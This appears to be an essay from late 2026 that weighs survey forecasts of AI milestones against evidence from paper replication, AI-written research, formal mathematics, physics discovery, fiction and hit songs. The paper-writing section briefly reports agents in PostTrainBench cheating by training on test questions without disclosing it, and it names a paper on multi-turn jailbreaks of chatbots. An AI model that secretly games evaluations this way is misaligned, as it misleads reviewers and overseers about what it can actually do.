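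A cheaper version of the test, PaperBench Code-Dev, checks only whether the code looks correct, without running it. AI caught up with people on this version within the year. *DeepCode* (Li et al., 2025) reported that its system scored 76% on three papers, against 72% for the best human attempts. Writing the code therefore seems easier than running the experiments and getting matching results. There is some reason to think that agents have improved at the harder part too, since those in PostTrainBench ran and repaired training jobs for hours. All the agents in the table above are also newer than PaperBench's first results, so the 21% is badly out of date as a guide to what AI can do in December 2026.

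Participants in the Reproducibility Challenge test a paper's central claims and don't have to repeat every experiment. They may use the authors' code, which PaperBench's rules forbid, but they must write a report explaining which claims held up, and reviewers judge whether the work supports the report. A participant who shows convincingly that a result does not reproduce has succeeded, whereas a PaperBench submission earns marks for matching the published result.

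AI can already do the most mechanical part of replicating a paper. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could run the code from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, and answer questions about its output. The best agent completed 21% of the hardest tasks in 2024. In December 2025, Kapoor declared the benchmark solved after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95%, once people had corrected errors in the grading.

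The verdict is **disputed**. AI can replicate many studies if that means rerunning the authors' code and checking the numbers. But neither PaperBench nor CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can decide which claims matter, investigate why an expected result didn't appear and defend its conclusion to reviewers. The most direct test would be to enter agents' reports in the challenge itself, without human editing. The predicted date of 2035 looks much too late, because agents already handle long experiments and the remaining gap is mostly in judgement and reporting.

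### Writing a new paper

In the last of the three tasks, AI gets a one-sentence research question, runs a study that helps answer it, and writes a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference. The task doesn't require AI to come up with the question, which is often the hardest part of research, or to get the paper accepted.

The Tokyo company Sakana AI made the first well-known attempt. Its system, the AI Scientist, proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments and writes up the results. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes submitting three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew some submissions might come from AI. One paper scored well enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. People chose the broad topic and picked the three papers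 from a larger batch, but did not edit the text.

Workshops are side meetings with lower standards than the main conference. This one accepted roughly 60% to 70% of submissions, so about two of every three typical papers were accepted. Only one of Sakana's three hand-picked papers was. The company judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. *Nature* published its researchers' later account of automating AI research in 2026, but that is not evidence that the system's own papers meet the standard.

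Intology, a startup, made a stronger claim in May 2025, when it announced that ACL, a leading conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main conference. *Tempest* presents a method for getting chatbots to break their safety rules over a conversation. Intology said that people had made the figures and fixed citations and formatting, which is a small contribution, but the task allows no human help. ACL is also not one of the six venues from which the survey drew its respondents, although its standards are comparable. A single announced success doesn't show how often the system's papers would be accepted.

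### How much acceptance proves

Reviewers often disagree about which papers are good. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of them (Beygelzimer et al., 2021), and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If both had chosen papers at random at the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

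This makes it easy to get a weak paper accepted by trying repeatedly. If reviewers accept a certain kind of weak paper one time in ten, a company that submits ten of them has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance. AI can produce papers very cheaply, so the number of attempts matters more for AI than for a human author who spends months on each paper.

Reviewers also rarely rerun the experiments, which is a problem when agents cheat, as happened in PostTrainBench. An agent that had trained on test questions without disclosing it could write a clear paper about its excellent results, and a reviewer who read only the paper would have little chance of noticing. AI-written mathematics is easier to trust in this respect because a computer can check a formal proof line by line.

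Acceptance is still a defensible measure, because human papers go through the same unreliable process and the survey question was about papers that a conference could accept, not papers that are true or important. The noise would largely average out over many submissions. If a company submitted 100 papers without picking the best ones, and reviewers accepted 23, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. That would be good evidence that the system performs at the level of a typical human submission. It wouldn't rule out invented or contaminated results, though, so someone would need to rerun at least a sample of the experiments. Sakana's three papers and Intology's one are far too few for the noise to average out.

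### Choosing the experiments

Another approach is to test the skills that go into a paper separately, such as deciding which experiment to run next. A fair test of that skill would have each model design experiments and draw conclusions, but use the same coding agent to run all the experiments, so that models that program better would have no advantage.

PostTrainBench doesn't separate the two skills in this way, but its results suggest that the choice of experiments depends partly on the system built around the model. Using the same model, GLM-5.2, the coding tool Claude Code scored 31.7%, over seven points less than TrainExplorer. Claude Code tended to stay with its first approach. It changed the training objective or the source of data between only 9.5% of consecutive training runs, compared with 37.5% for TrainExplorer. TrainExplorer consults a library of more than 300 papers before it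 starts, then changes one component at a time so that it can tell what caused a change in the score. In tests on the smallest base model, removing the library lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the one-change rule lowered it by 3.6. A lab could build good research practices like these into a system in advance.

AI is still weak at judging research proposals before anyone has run an experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers in 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. This weakness would matter a great deal for an AI system that had to set its own research agenda, but it matters less for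 this task because a person has already chosen the question.

The verdict on writing a paper is **disputed**. ACL's main conference accepted a paper that AI mostly produced 19 months after the survey, but people made the figures and corrected details. There is not yet a set of papers that AI wrote from one-sentence questions, that nobody edited or selected, and whose experiments someone else has rerun. The predicted date is 2042, which would be 12 years too late even if AI didn't meet the strict version of the task until 2030.

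## Contest problems, new theorems and famous open problems

AI now writes many of its proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check, so there is little doubt about which theorems it has proved. They include two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It is less clear how much people helped. AI has matched the best entrants in the Putnam competition, which was one of the survey's three mathematics tasks. It is disputed whether AI has met the other two, which were to solve a famous open problem and to routinely produce theorems fit for top journals. A related physics task, working out the equations that govern a virtual world, is also disputed.

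### The Putnam competition

The Putnam is a yearly contest for undergraduates in the United States, Canada and Mexico, run by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). Entrants get two three-hour sessions to solve twelve problems worth ten points each, and they must write full proofs. More than 4,300 students entered in December 2025. Their median score was 2 out of 120 and the top score was 110, according to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026).

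The startup Axiom tried the same problems with AxiomProver, an AI system that writes its proofs in Lean. An official proctor sent Axiom each half of the exam once that session had begun, as Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes. AxiomProver solved eight problems by the end of the exam and the other four over the following days, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. The score table in the MAA's *2025 Putnam Announcement of Winners* (2026) shows where those totals would have placed it, at ten points per solved problem:

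| Entrant | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Best student | 110 | 1 |
| Fifth-best student | 99 | 5 |
| AxiomProver at the end of the exam | 80 | 19 |
| AxiomProver a few days later | 120 | above all students |

Lean, rather than the MAA's examiners, checked AxiomProver's proofs, and the solutions are also claimed to pass SafeVerify, a tool that guards against cheating in proofs (Zhao, 2026, *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*). Lean is stricter than a human marker because it gives no credit for a proof with a gap. Its weak point is that a careless translation of a question into Lean can make the problem easier. Axiom has published its files, so anyone can compare them with the exam.

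AxiomProver solved some problems that almost no student did, including A4, on which only six of the top 507 students got full marks. A4 asks for the smallest size of square matrix that allows 2,025 matrices to be arranged in a ring so that each commutes with its two neighbours and with no other matrix in the ring. (Two matrices commute if multiplying them in either order gives the same result.) The answer is three by three. Most of Axiom's mathematicians would have started with algebra, but AxiomProver chose a direction in three-dimensional space for each matrix and used the matrix that projects onto that direction. Two such projections commute only if their directions are the same or at right angles, so it was enough to find 2,025 directions in which only neighbours are perpendicular.

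The main objection to calling the task met is that AxiomProver was slow. It took 518 minutes on problem A5. Eighty points would have put it behind 18 students, and even that total was generous. It spent 185 minutes on problem A2, slightly more than a student's whole session, so it must have kept working on morning problems after the students had to stop.

But much of this time went on writing the proofs in Lean, which students don't have to do. Axiom says that its own team found the same argument for A5 as AxiomProver did, and that a person could sketch it in a couple of paragraphs. The Lean version has 2,054 lines. The survey's wording also sets no time limit. It requires AI to "perform as well as the best human entrants", whereas the laundry task requires it to work "as well and as fast as" a shop employee. The verdict is **met**, although a grader who treats the six hours as part of the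 contest could reasonably call it disputed.

The predicted date was between about 2030 and 2033, so AI was at least four years early. Researchers in the 2016 survey had predicted 2051, according to Alexander.

### A famous open problem

Respondents gave their latest forecast, 2050, for a task with two conditions. AI must solve at least one of a list of famous problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and it must do so "without more input from humans". Several results from 2026 clearly satisfy one of the conditions, but it is hard to find one that clearly satisfies both.

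#### Navier–Stokes

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. The question is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Viscosity tends to smooth the motion out, which makes such a breakdown harder to produce. The official problem offers four statements, labelled A to D, and a proof of any one of them solves it. A and B say that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. C and D say that a smooth force can make it break down.

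The agents proved C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes their solution as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti, shrinking and speeding up while its total energy stays finite. The terms in the equation grow without limit but cancel precisely, which keeps the outside force smooth.

The approach came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had produced a breakdown by stacking infinitely many smooth flows on top of one another, but the combined force was no longer smooth. Using published work doesn't count against the agents, since any mathematician would do the same.

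The decisions OpenAI's staff made during the run matter more. They started with all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others, which is very close to the survey's "given a list". They gave the different versions of Navier–Stokes to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem in about 50 hours, showing that a fluid with no viscosity can break down even without an outside force. After seeing this, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the new proof. They also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on to the others.

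The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and had received some of this guidance. It produced the proof 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. Quanta Magazine reported that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

OpenAI says the findings in the follow-up prompts came from the agents, but its staff chose which problem was worth the effort and when to share ideas between groups. These are a research leader's decisions, which the task leaves to the AI. OpenAI didn't hand them to another agent, but an agent could probably have made them just as well, and a lab could build such a system in much less than the year that the definition of feasible allows.

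The origin of some of the ideas is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's models. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from that work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also notes the proofs differ significantly.

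#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is older and more famous. It concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for numbers s greater than 1. Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from a well-understood set, every point where it equals zero has real part ½. These zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its expected value.

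On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid, according to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

The Riemann hypothesis fits the survey's list as well as any problem, but Claude had human help with it. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof," Alpöge wrote in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). He has described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). Claude may have done most of the work, but the task rules out the kind of input a specialist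 gives by guiding the approach.

#### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

AI had already disproved two other old conjectures that year. The first was Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten square grid with unit spacing has 100 points and 180 such pairs, and some other arrangements of 100 points have more. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible count grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. Their checks don't show how many prompts the model needed.

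The second was the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in July 2026, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

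Anyone with algebra software can check a counterexample like this by computing the determinant and finding two different inputs that give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that it was extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The problem is famous enough, since Stephen Smale included it in a 1998 list of mathematical problems for the next century. But a professional mathematician worked with the model here too, so the result is weak evidence that AI could have done it alone.

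#### Four thousand problems and one prompt

OpenAI's largest release is the best evidence on how much human input such results need. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It had solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

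Most of these runs used a single prompt, so they meet the "without more input" condition, which the Riemann proof does not. It is less certain that the problems qualify. The 372 include partial progress, which isn't enough for this task, and a list of 4,000 problems inevitably contains many that few mathematicians have heard of. One full solution would be enough if it came from a single prompt and settled a problem comparable to those on the Millennium or Smale lists.

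The verdict is **disputed**. AI has solved problems prominent enough to qualify with some human steering, and many other problems without any. There is little reason to think it will take until 2050 for AI to solve a qualifying problem without steering, and if that happens by 2030, the forecast will have been at least 20 years too late.

### Theorems fit for top journals

The task on publishable theorems has a lower bar for difficulty, because top journals publish many results far less famous than the Riemann hypothesis. However, AI must produce them "routinely and autonomously", and the task includes "generating the theorems to prove". A system that only proves theorems people give it would therefore fail.

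The evidence that AI can prove new theorems is strong. A solution to a Millennium Prize Problem is plainly fit for a top journal, and the release of 722 manuscripts suggests that AI can now produce new results in large numbers. According to the Xena Project, a group that promotes formal proofs, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. People have to check the other 400 or so by reading them, and it is unclear how many of the 722 a top journal would accept.

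AI has much less of a record in choosing what to prove. In January 2026, Axiom described the usual division of labour as "humans pose problems, machines find proofs". It said research is harder than a contest in this respect because a contest problem comes with a statement to prove, whereas a researcher must first introduce definitions and decide how to look at the subject.

The clearest case of AI choosing its own theorem was unplanned. In August 2026, three months before the full proof, Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed but proved something else about the zeros that the hypothesis describes. Mathematicians already knew that at least 41.6% of them have real part ½, and the model raised this to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. It first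 tried 650 ideas that didn't work, then coordinated about 60 subagents. Scientific American reported that the staff watching it did little more than tell it to believe in itself and keep going.

Even a figure of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because zeros that break the rule could exist and still make up 0% of the total. Square numbers are a similar case. There are infinitely many of them, but only 1,000 up to a million, or 0.1%, and their share of the whole numbers keeps falling towards zero as the range grows. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that none of these approaches had a path to proving the hypothesis.

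The new bound is still a substantial theorem, and nobody had asked for it. The model offered to write up the work as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two Anthropic mathematicians checked it, and the company sent the paper to two outside experts. But choosing this theorem took less imagination than the task seems to require. Number theorists had been raising the same percentage for decades, so the model found a well-known target near the one it had missed, rather than thinking of a new question and seeing that the answer would interest people. OpenAI's model must have made similar choices whenever it reported progress on a problem without solving it, because it had to pick a special case or a weaker statement that it could prove.

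Peer-reviewed journals have begun to accept proofs by AI. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that several proofs by AxiomProver have appeared alongside conventional papers that people can read. Ken Ono, a mathematician at Axiom, said the company was, to its knowledge, the first to publish in journals this explicitly. But passing peer review is a lower bar than being published in a top journal, and these papers don't show AI choosing the theorems.

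Top journals can take a year or more to review a paper, so most of the work from autumn 2026 could not have appeared in one yet. That doesn't affect the verdict, because the task requires only that the theorems be publishable. Bad writing matters less than it might seem for the same reason. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof from the work with Alpöge "the most horrendous I have ever read", according to Quanta Magazine, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fill more than 250,000 pages. Journal editors would want a clearer account of either proof, but the theorems would be no less important.

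The verdict is **disputed**, because AI can prove theorems at this level but has not shown that it can routinely choose good ones to prove. A direct test would be to give a system a field of mathematics without a list of problems, let it pick what to prove, and have journal editors judge everything it produced. The choice of theorems will take longer to assess than the proofs, because computers can check proofs but only mathematicians can say whether the theorems are interesting. Respondents in 2023 predicted 2045 for this task, and Alexander gives 2066 as the date from the 2016 survey, both of which now look very late.

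### The equations of a virtual world

In the last of the four tasks, an AI spends time in a virtual world and then writes down the differential equations that govern it. Grace and colleagues gave respondents the example of a game engine in which Newtonian mechanics holds exactly. The AI experiments with a ball and has to output Newton's laws of motion.

It could start by dropping the ball and recording its height x every h seconds. The speed v and acceleration a at any moment are then roughly

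v ≈ (x(t + h) − x(t − h)) / 2h and a ≈ (x(t + h) − 2x(t) + x(t − h)) / h².

Next it lists terms that might appear in the law, such as a constant, v and v², and finds the combination that best predicts the acceleration. It drops terms that contribute almost nothing, which leaves a short equation. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz published a well-known version of this method in 2016, so the fitting itself was not new when the survey took place.

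Choosing the experiments is harder. Suppose the ball accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared when it is at rest, and at 7.8 when it is falling at 4 metres per second. Air resistance proportional to speed fits both measurements, and so does air resistance proportional to the square of the speed. The two laws give very different predictions at 8 metres per second:

| Falling speed (m/s) | Resistance 0.5v | Resistance 0.125v² |
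|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 1.8 |

An agent that realises this will drop the ball from higher up, but one that settles for an equation that fits its data may stop too soon and report the wrong law.

Measurement errors make the problem worse, because the formula for acceleration divides by h². With readings every tenth of a second, errors of one millimetre in the heights can shift the estimated acceleration by up to 0.4 m/s², a fifth of the effect of air resistance at 4 metres per second. The agent may be able to read exact positions in a game engine, but not if it has to judge them from the screen image.

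The survey's example, in which an agent experiments with a ball in a game engine and works out Newton's laws, is no longer a good test. Any current language model can write out those laws without doing any experiments, because its training text contains them thousands of times. A fair test needs a world with unfamiliar laws and an agent that can't read the equations in the engine's code.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) alters known laws of physics to keep models from answering from memory, for example by changing how a force weakens with distance. It has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, and a model has to run its own experiments on a simulated system to find the altered law. The strongest of the 11 models tested could do this in simpler systems, but they did much worse when the systems were more complicated or the measurements contained even a little noise. Being able to run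 code sometimes made the better models less successful, because they stopped exploring and settled for an equation that was only approximately right.

Those models are more than a year old, and AI has become much better at mathematics since then, so the results probably understate what current AI can do. NewtonBench is also narrower than the survey's task. In NewtonBench, a model chooses settings for an experiment and gets numbers back, whereas the agent in the survey's task explores a world and works out for itself what is worth measuring.

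The verdict is **disputed**, and the predicted date is 2035. AI can find unfamiliar laws by experiment in simple simulated systems, which meets the task on a loose reading. A stricter reading requires it to recover the full equations of a world that it has explored freely, which has not been clearly demonstrated. A lab would need little more than a modified game engine and a current model to try this, so the lack of a demonstration may be due more to low interest than to difficulty.

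## Bestselling fiction and hit songs

It is disputed whether AI has met any of the survey's three tasks in fiction and music: writing a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list, composing a song good enough for the US Top 40, and producing a song that experienced listeners cannot tell from a particular artist's new work. A song that AI probably generated has reached No. 58 on the main American singles chart, and readers have bought tens of thousands of copies of novels that appear to contain a lot of AI text. But there is no test for a novel or a song comparable to a computer's check of a proof, and sales are a poor substitute.

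### What a place on a chart proves

A book's sales can depend more on the author's fame than on the quality of the text. In April 2013 the crime novel *The Cuckoo's Calling* came out under the unknown name Robert Galbraith. It sold about 1,500 hardback copies in Britain in three months. In July a newspaper revealed that J. K. Rowling had written it, and within days the same book was Amazon's top seller.

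Luck also affects which songs become hits. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people could listen to and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Most participants belonged to one of eight groups, and each group could see only its own download counts. The best songs, as judged by people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. Songs in between could finish almost anywhere, and one of them came first in one group and 40th in another.

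A hit is therefore decent evidence that a novel or song was good enough, unless it sold because of a famous name. Most good novels and songs flop too, so a flop is much weaker evidence that a work wasn't good enough.

A publisher could settle the question for fiction by publishing AI-written novels alongside first novels by people, all under unknown names and with equal marketing budgets. It would have to keep the prompts and drafts so that nobody could dispute who wrote what. If editors at large publishers read a big batch of unlabelled AI manuscripts and rejected nearly all of them while buying human ones, that would be good evidence that AI still can't do the task. A record label could run the same kind of trial with songs much faster.

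### Novels

Respondents in 2023 expected AI to manage a bestseller by about 2030. Earlier surveys gave much later dates:

| Survey | Predicted date | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2049 or 2059 | 33 or 43 |
| 2019 | 2034 | 15 |
| 2023 | about 2030 | 7 |

The abstract of the paper on the 2016 survey gives 2049, but a later comparison gives 2059 for the same survey. The 2019 survey was a separate project with different respondents, so its date isn't strictly comparable with the other two. If that date is roughly right, most of the shift came before 2019, several years before ChatGPT.

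Many people have since tried to sell AI-written books. The Week's *When bots write books* (2026) cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study that detected AI writing in about half of Amazon's new books from 2025, compared with 23% two years earlier. Most such books probably sell few copies. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Coral Hart, who talks openly about using AI, published 200 romance novels in a year under 21 pen names and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies in all, or about 250 per novel.

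The best sales data come from *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which covers a random sample of 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers ran the full text of each novel through an AI detector and matched the results to daily Amazon sales. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text.

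| Share of text detected as AI | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of the top 5% by early sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 72% | 73% |
| More than 25% | 20% | 12% | 10% |

Based on these shares, about 6% of the books with no detected AI text reached the top 5%, compared with just under 3% of the books with a lot of it. Books with a lot of AI text tend to sell less well, but the gap is smaller than people who call it "slop" might expect. The writing may not be the cause, since someone who publishes dozens of books a year has less time to promote each one.

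Books with more than 25% AI text had almost no sales in early 2023 and about a fifth of the sample's sales by the spring of 2026. Part of that growth came from there being more of these books, so it doesn't show that the average one got better.

The survey's task needs only one success, so the top-selling books are more informative than the average. Chakrabarty and colleagues found 15 books with a lot of AI text that had each brought in more than $220,000. The highest earner made $643,000 from 80,431 copies, which would be about 1,550 copies a week if spread evenly over a year. Estimates of the sales needed to make the *Times* list are usually several thousand copies in a single week, so a book with those yearly sales could make the list if enough of them came in the same week.

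#### The case of *Daggermouth*

One of the flagged books has become a bestseller under a major publisher. *Daggermouth*, by H. M. Wolfe, is a love story between a president's son and the assassin hired to kill him. Wolfe first published it as a Kindle e-book. It spent months on *USA Today*'s best-seller list, and in February 2026 Simon & Schuster paid a seven-figure sum for it and a sequel, according to an Atlantic article translated into Arabic as Annabaa's *أول رواية مكتوبة بالذكاء الاصطناعي تدخل قوائم الأكثر مبيعًا؟*. In August the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly* ranked the new hardback No. 1 in hardcover fiction, in a list reproduced in WTOP's *US-Best-Sellers-Books-PW* (2026). It ranked lower at independent bookshops, though, coming tenth for the week to 2 August, according to Authorlink's *The Indie Bestsellers List* (2026). *Publishers Weekly* and the *Times* compile their lists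 separately, but a novel that tops one would normally appear on the other.

The detector reportedly classed 60% of the book as AI text. Wolfe denies using AI, and The Atlantic conceded that there was "no definitive proof", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026). Mohit Iyyer, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told the magazine it was "almost statistically impossible" for an entirely human book to get such a score. That may be true of a typical book, but the detector flagged about 2,900 books in this sample. Even if it was right about 99% of them, it wrongly flagged about 29, and nobody can tell which ones from the score alone.

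Counting *Daggermouth* and the sales figures as separate evidence is also unwise. The Atlantic's article says that no book in the flagged group was more popular, so the 80,431 copies may well be *Daggermouth*'s. The other 14 high earners therefore matter more, because a detector that could be wrong about one of them is unlikely to be wrong about all of them.

Even if the detector's result for *Daggermouth* is correct, a person could have planned the plot, written the other 40% and revised the AI's text. Unlike the seven newer tasks, this one isn't worded to rule out human help, but the task is still for AI to write the novel.

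#### Cancelled books

Publishers have dropped several novels over suspected AI use. Hachette cancelled Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found it was largely AI-generated. Ballard had self-published it the year before. It had more than 4,900 ratings on Goodreads, averaging 3.51 out of five stars, according to The Nightly's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use*. Ballard denied personally using AI in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Plot Twist*. In November, the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien, citing undisclosed AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

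The most valuable of these deals was for a first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* by Jerry Falade. Fourteen publishers bid for the American rights, and an imprint of Macmillan won with an offer of more than $2 million. The deal collapsed in July 2026 when Falade's agents withdrew their support over concerns about AI, according to The Week. Falade says AI helped only with research. If that is true, the case isn't evidence about AI's writing. If AI wrote much of the book, the bids would be better evidence of AI's writing quality than sales figures, because the publishers read the manuscript before it was advertised.

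These cancellations also make the task harder to judge. An author who admits to using AI may lose a contract, and Hart advises others not to disclose it. Authors whose AI-written novels have the best chance of reaching the list therefore have the most reason not to say they used AI.

#### Blind comparisons

Blind tests avoid the problem of fame, but they have used very short texts. In one preregistered experiment, professionally trained writers and three AI models (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 prize-winning authors. The 159 judges were students from leading American writing programmes and ordinary readers. When the models worked from prompts alone, the students strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for the AI passages was 0.13 on quality and 0.16 on style, where 1 would mean no preference. Ordinary readers were more divided.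 But after the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the students preferred the AI passages.

The Common Reader's *The Quiet Revolution That Is Rendering Us Illiterate* recounts that the novelist Vauhini Vara then asked the researchers to try the method on Vara's own books. The model received summaries of four passages from Vara's unfinished novel and wrote its own versions, some of which Vara preferred to the originals. Several friends who compared the versions blind guessed wrong on all four passages. Random guessing would produce that result only one time in sixteen, so these friends had probably noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

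The longest passages in the experiment were 450 words, and a typical novel of 90,000 words is 200 times as long. Readers can judge a sentence or a joke in a passage that short, but not whether a novel's plot holds together or its characters become tiresome. Vara had also decided what happened in each scene, which is a large part of writing a bestseller. The task also allows a short story, which at 5,000 words would be only about 11 times as long as those passages. But the *Times* ranks books, so a story could hardly reach its list except in a collection.

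The verdict on bestselling fiction is **disputed**. Novels with a lot of detected AI text have sold at close to the required level, but nobody has confirmed that AI wrote any of them, and the blind tests don't cover whole books. The forecast of about 2030 looks reasonable, though AI may reach the milestone slightly sooner. A lab that spent a year on the problem could generate thousands of plots and drafts and pay readers to choose between them, which would be a much more serious attempt than most of those on Amazon.

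### Songs on the charts

The song task requires a complete audio file, so AI has to supply the singing and the instruments as well as the tune. Several companies sell software that does this. The US Top 40 usually means the top 40 places on the Billboard Hot 100, which combines streaming, radio play and sales across all genres. AI songs have done well on three charts, none of which quite matches the task:

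| Song | Chart | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust | Billboard Country Digital Song Sales, 2025 | 1 |
| "Rubberz" by Fenix Flexin | Billboard Hot 100, 2026 | 58 |
| An AI-generated ballad | Melon, a South Korean streaming service, November 2026 | 1 |

"Walk My Walk," by the virtual artist Breaking Rust, is the weakest evidence of the three, even though it topped a Billboard chart. The chart counts only paid downloads of country songs, and few people still buy downloads. About a thousand sales are enough to appear on it, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026).

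"Rubberz", which the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin released in June 2026 with the producer Purps on the Beat, came much closer, climbing to within 18 places of the Top 40. Defector's *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts* calls it the first AI record on the Hot 100. XXL's *Fenix Flexin’s Viral Song ‘Rubberz’ Has People Convinced It’s AI* reports that the rapper answered "No sir" when asked whether the song was AI.

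The evidence against that denial is fairly strong. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) describes how another producer, Medasin, easily reproduced the vocal style with a music generator called Treblo. Lyrical themes from "Rubberz" also kept appearing in Treblo's output, which suggests that the software may have written some of the words. One early audio clip had "Sonauto", Treblo's former name, in its filename. Fenix Flexin posted a video of the song's separate vocal and instrumental tracks as proof of having made it, but deleted the video after Medasin showed that software can split any finished recording into such tracks.

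Treblo then released a tool for recognising its own output. Stereogum ran "Rubberz" through it and got the result "Very likely Treblo". The company, which has an obvious interest in being associated with a hit, puts the tool's false positive rate below one in 10,000. The result is still more convincing than the detector's score for *Daggermouth*, because Stereogum tested a single song that people already suspected for other reasons, whereas the detector scanned thousands of novels and was bound to make some mistakes.

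It is unclear how much of the song's success came from its quality. Fenix Flexin already had a following as a member of the group Shoreline Mafia, and the argument over AI brought the song more publicity. Stereogum's writer called it "genuinely terrible". But songs by better-known rappers have reached millions of people without becoming hits, so "Rubberz" must have appealed to listeners in some way. Luck affects these rankings so much that a song that peaks at 58 could probably have made the Top 40 in a better week.

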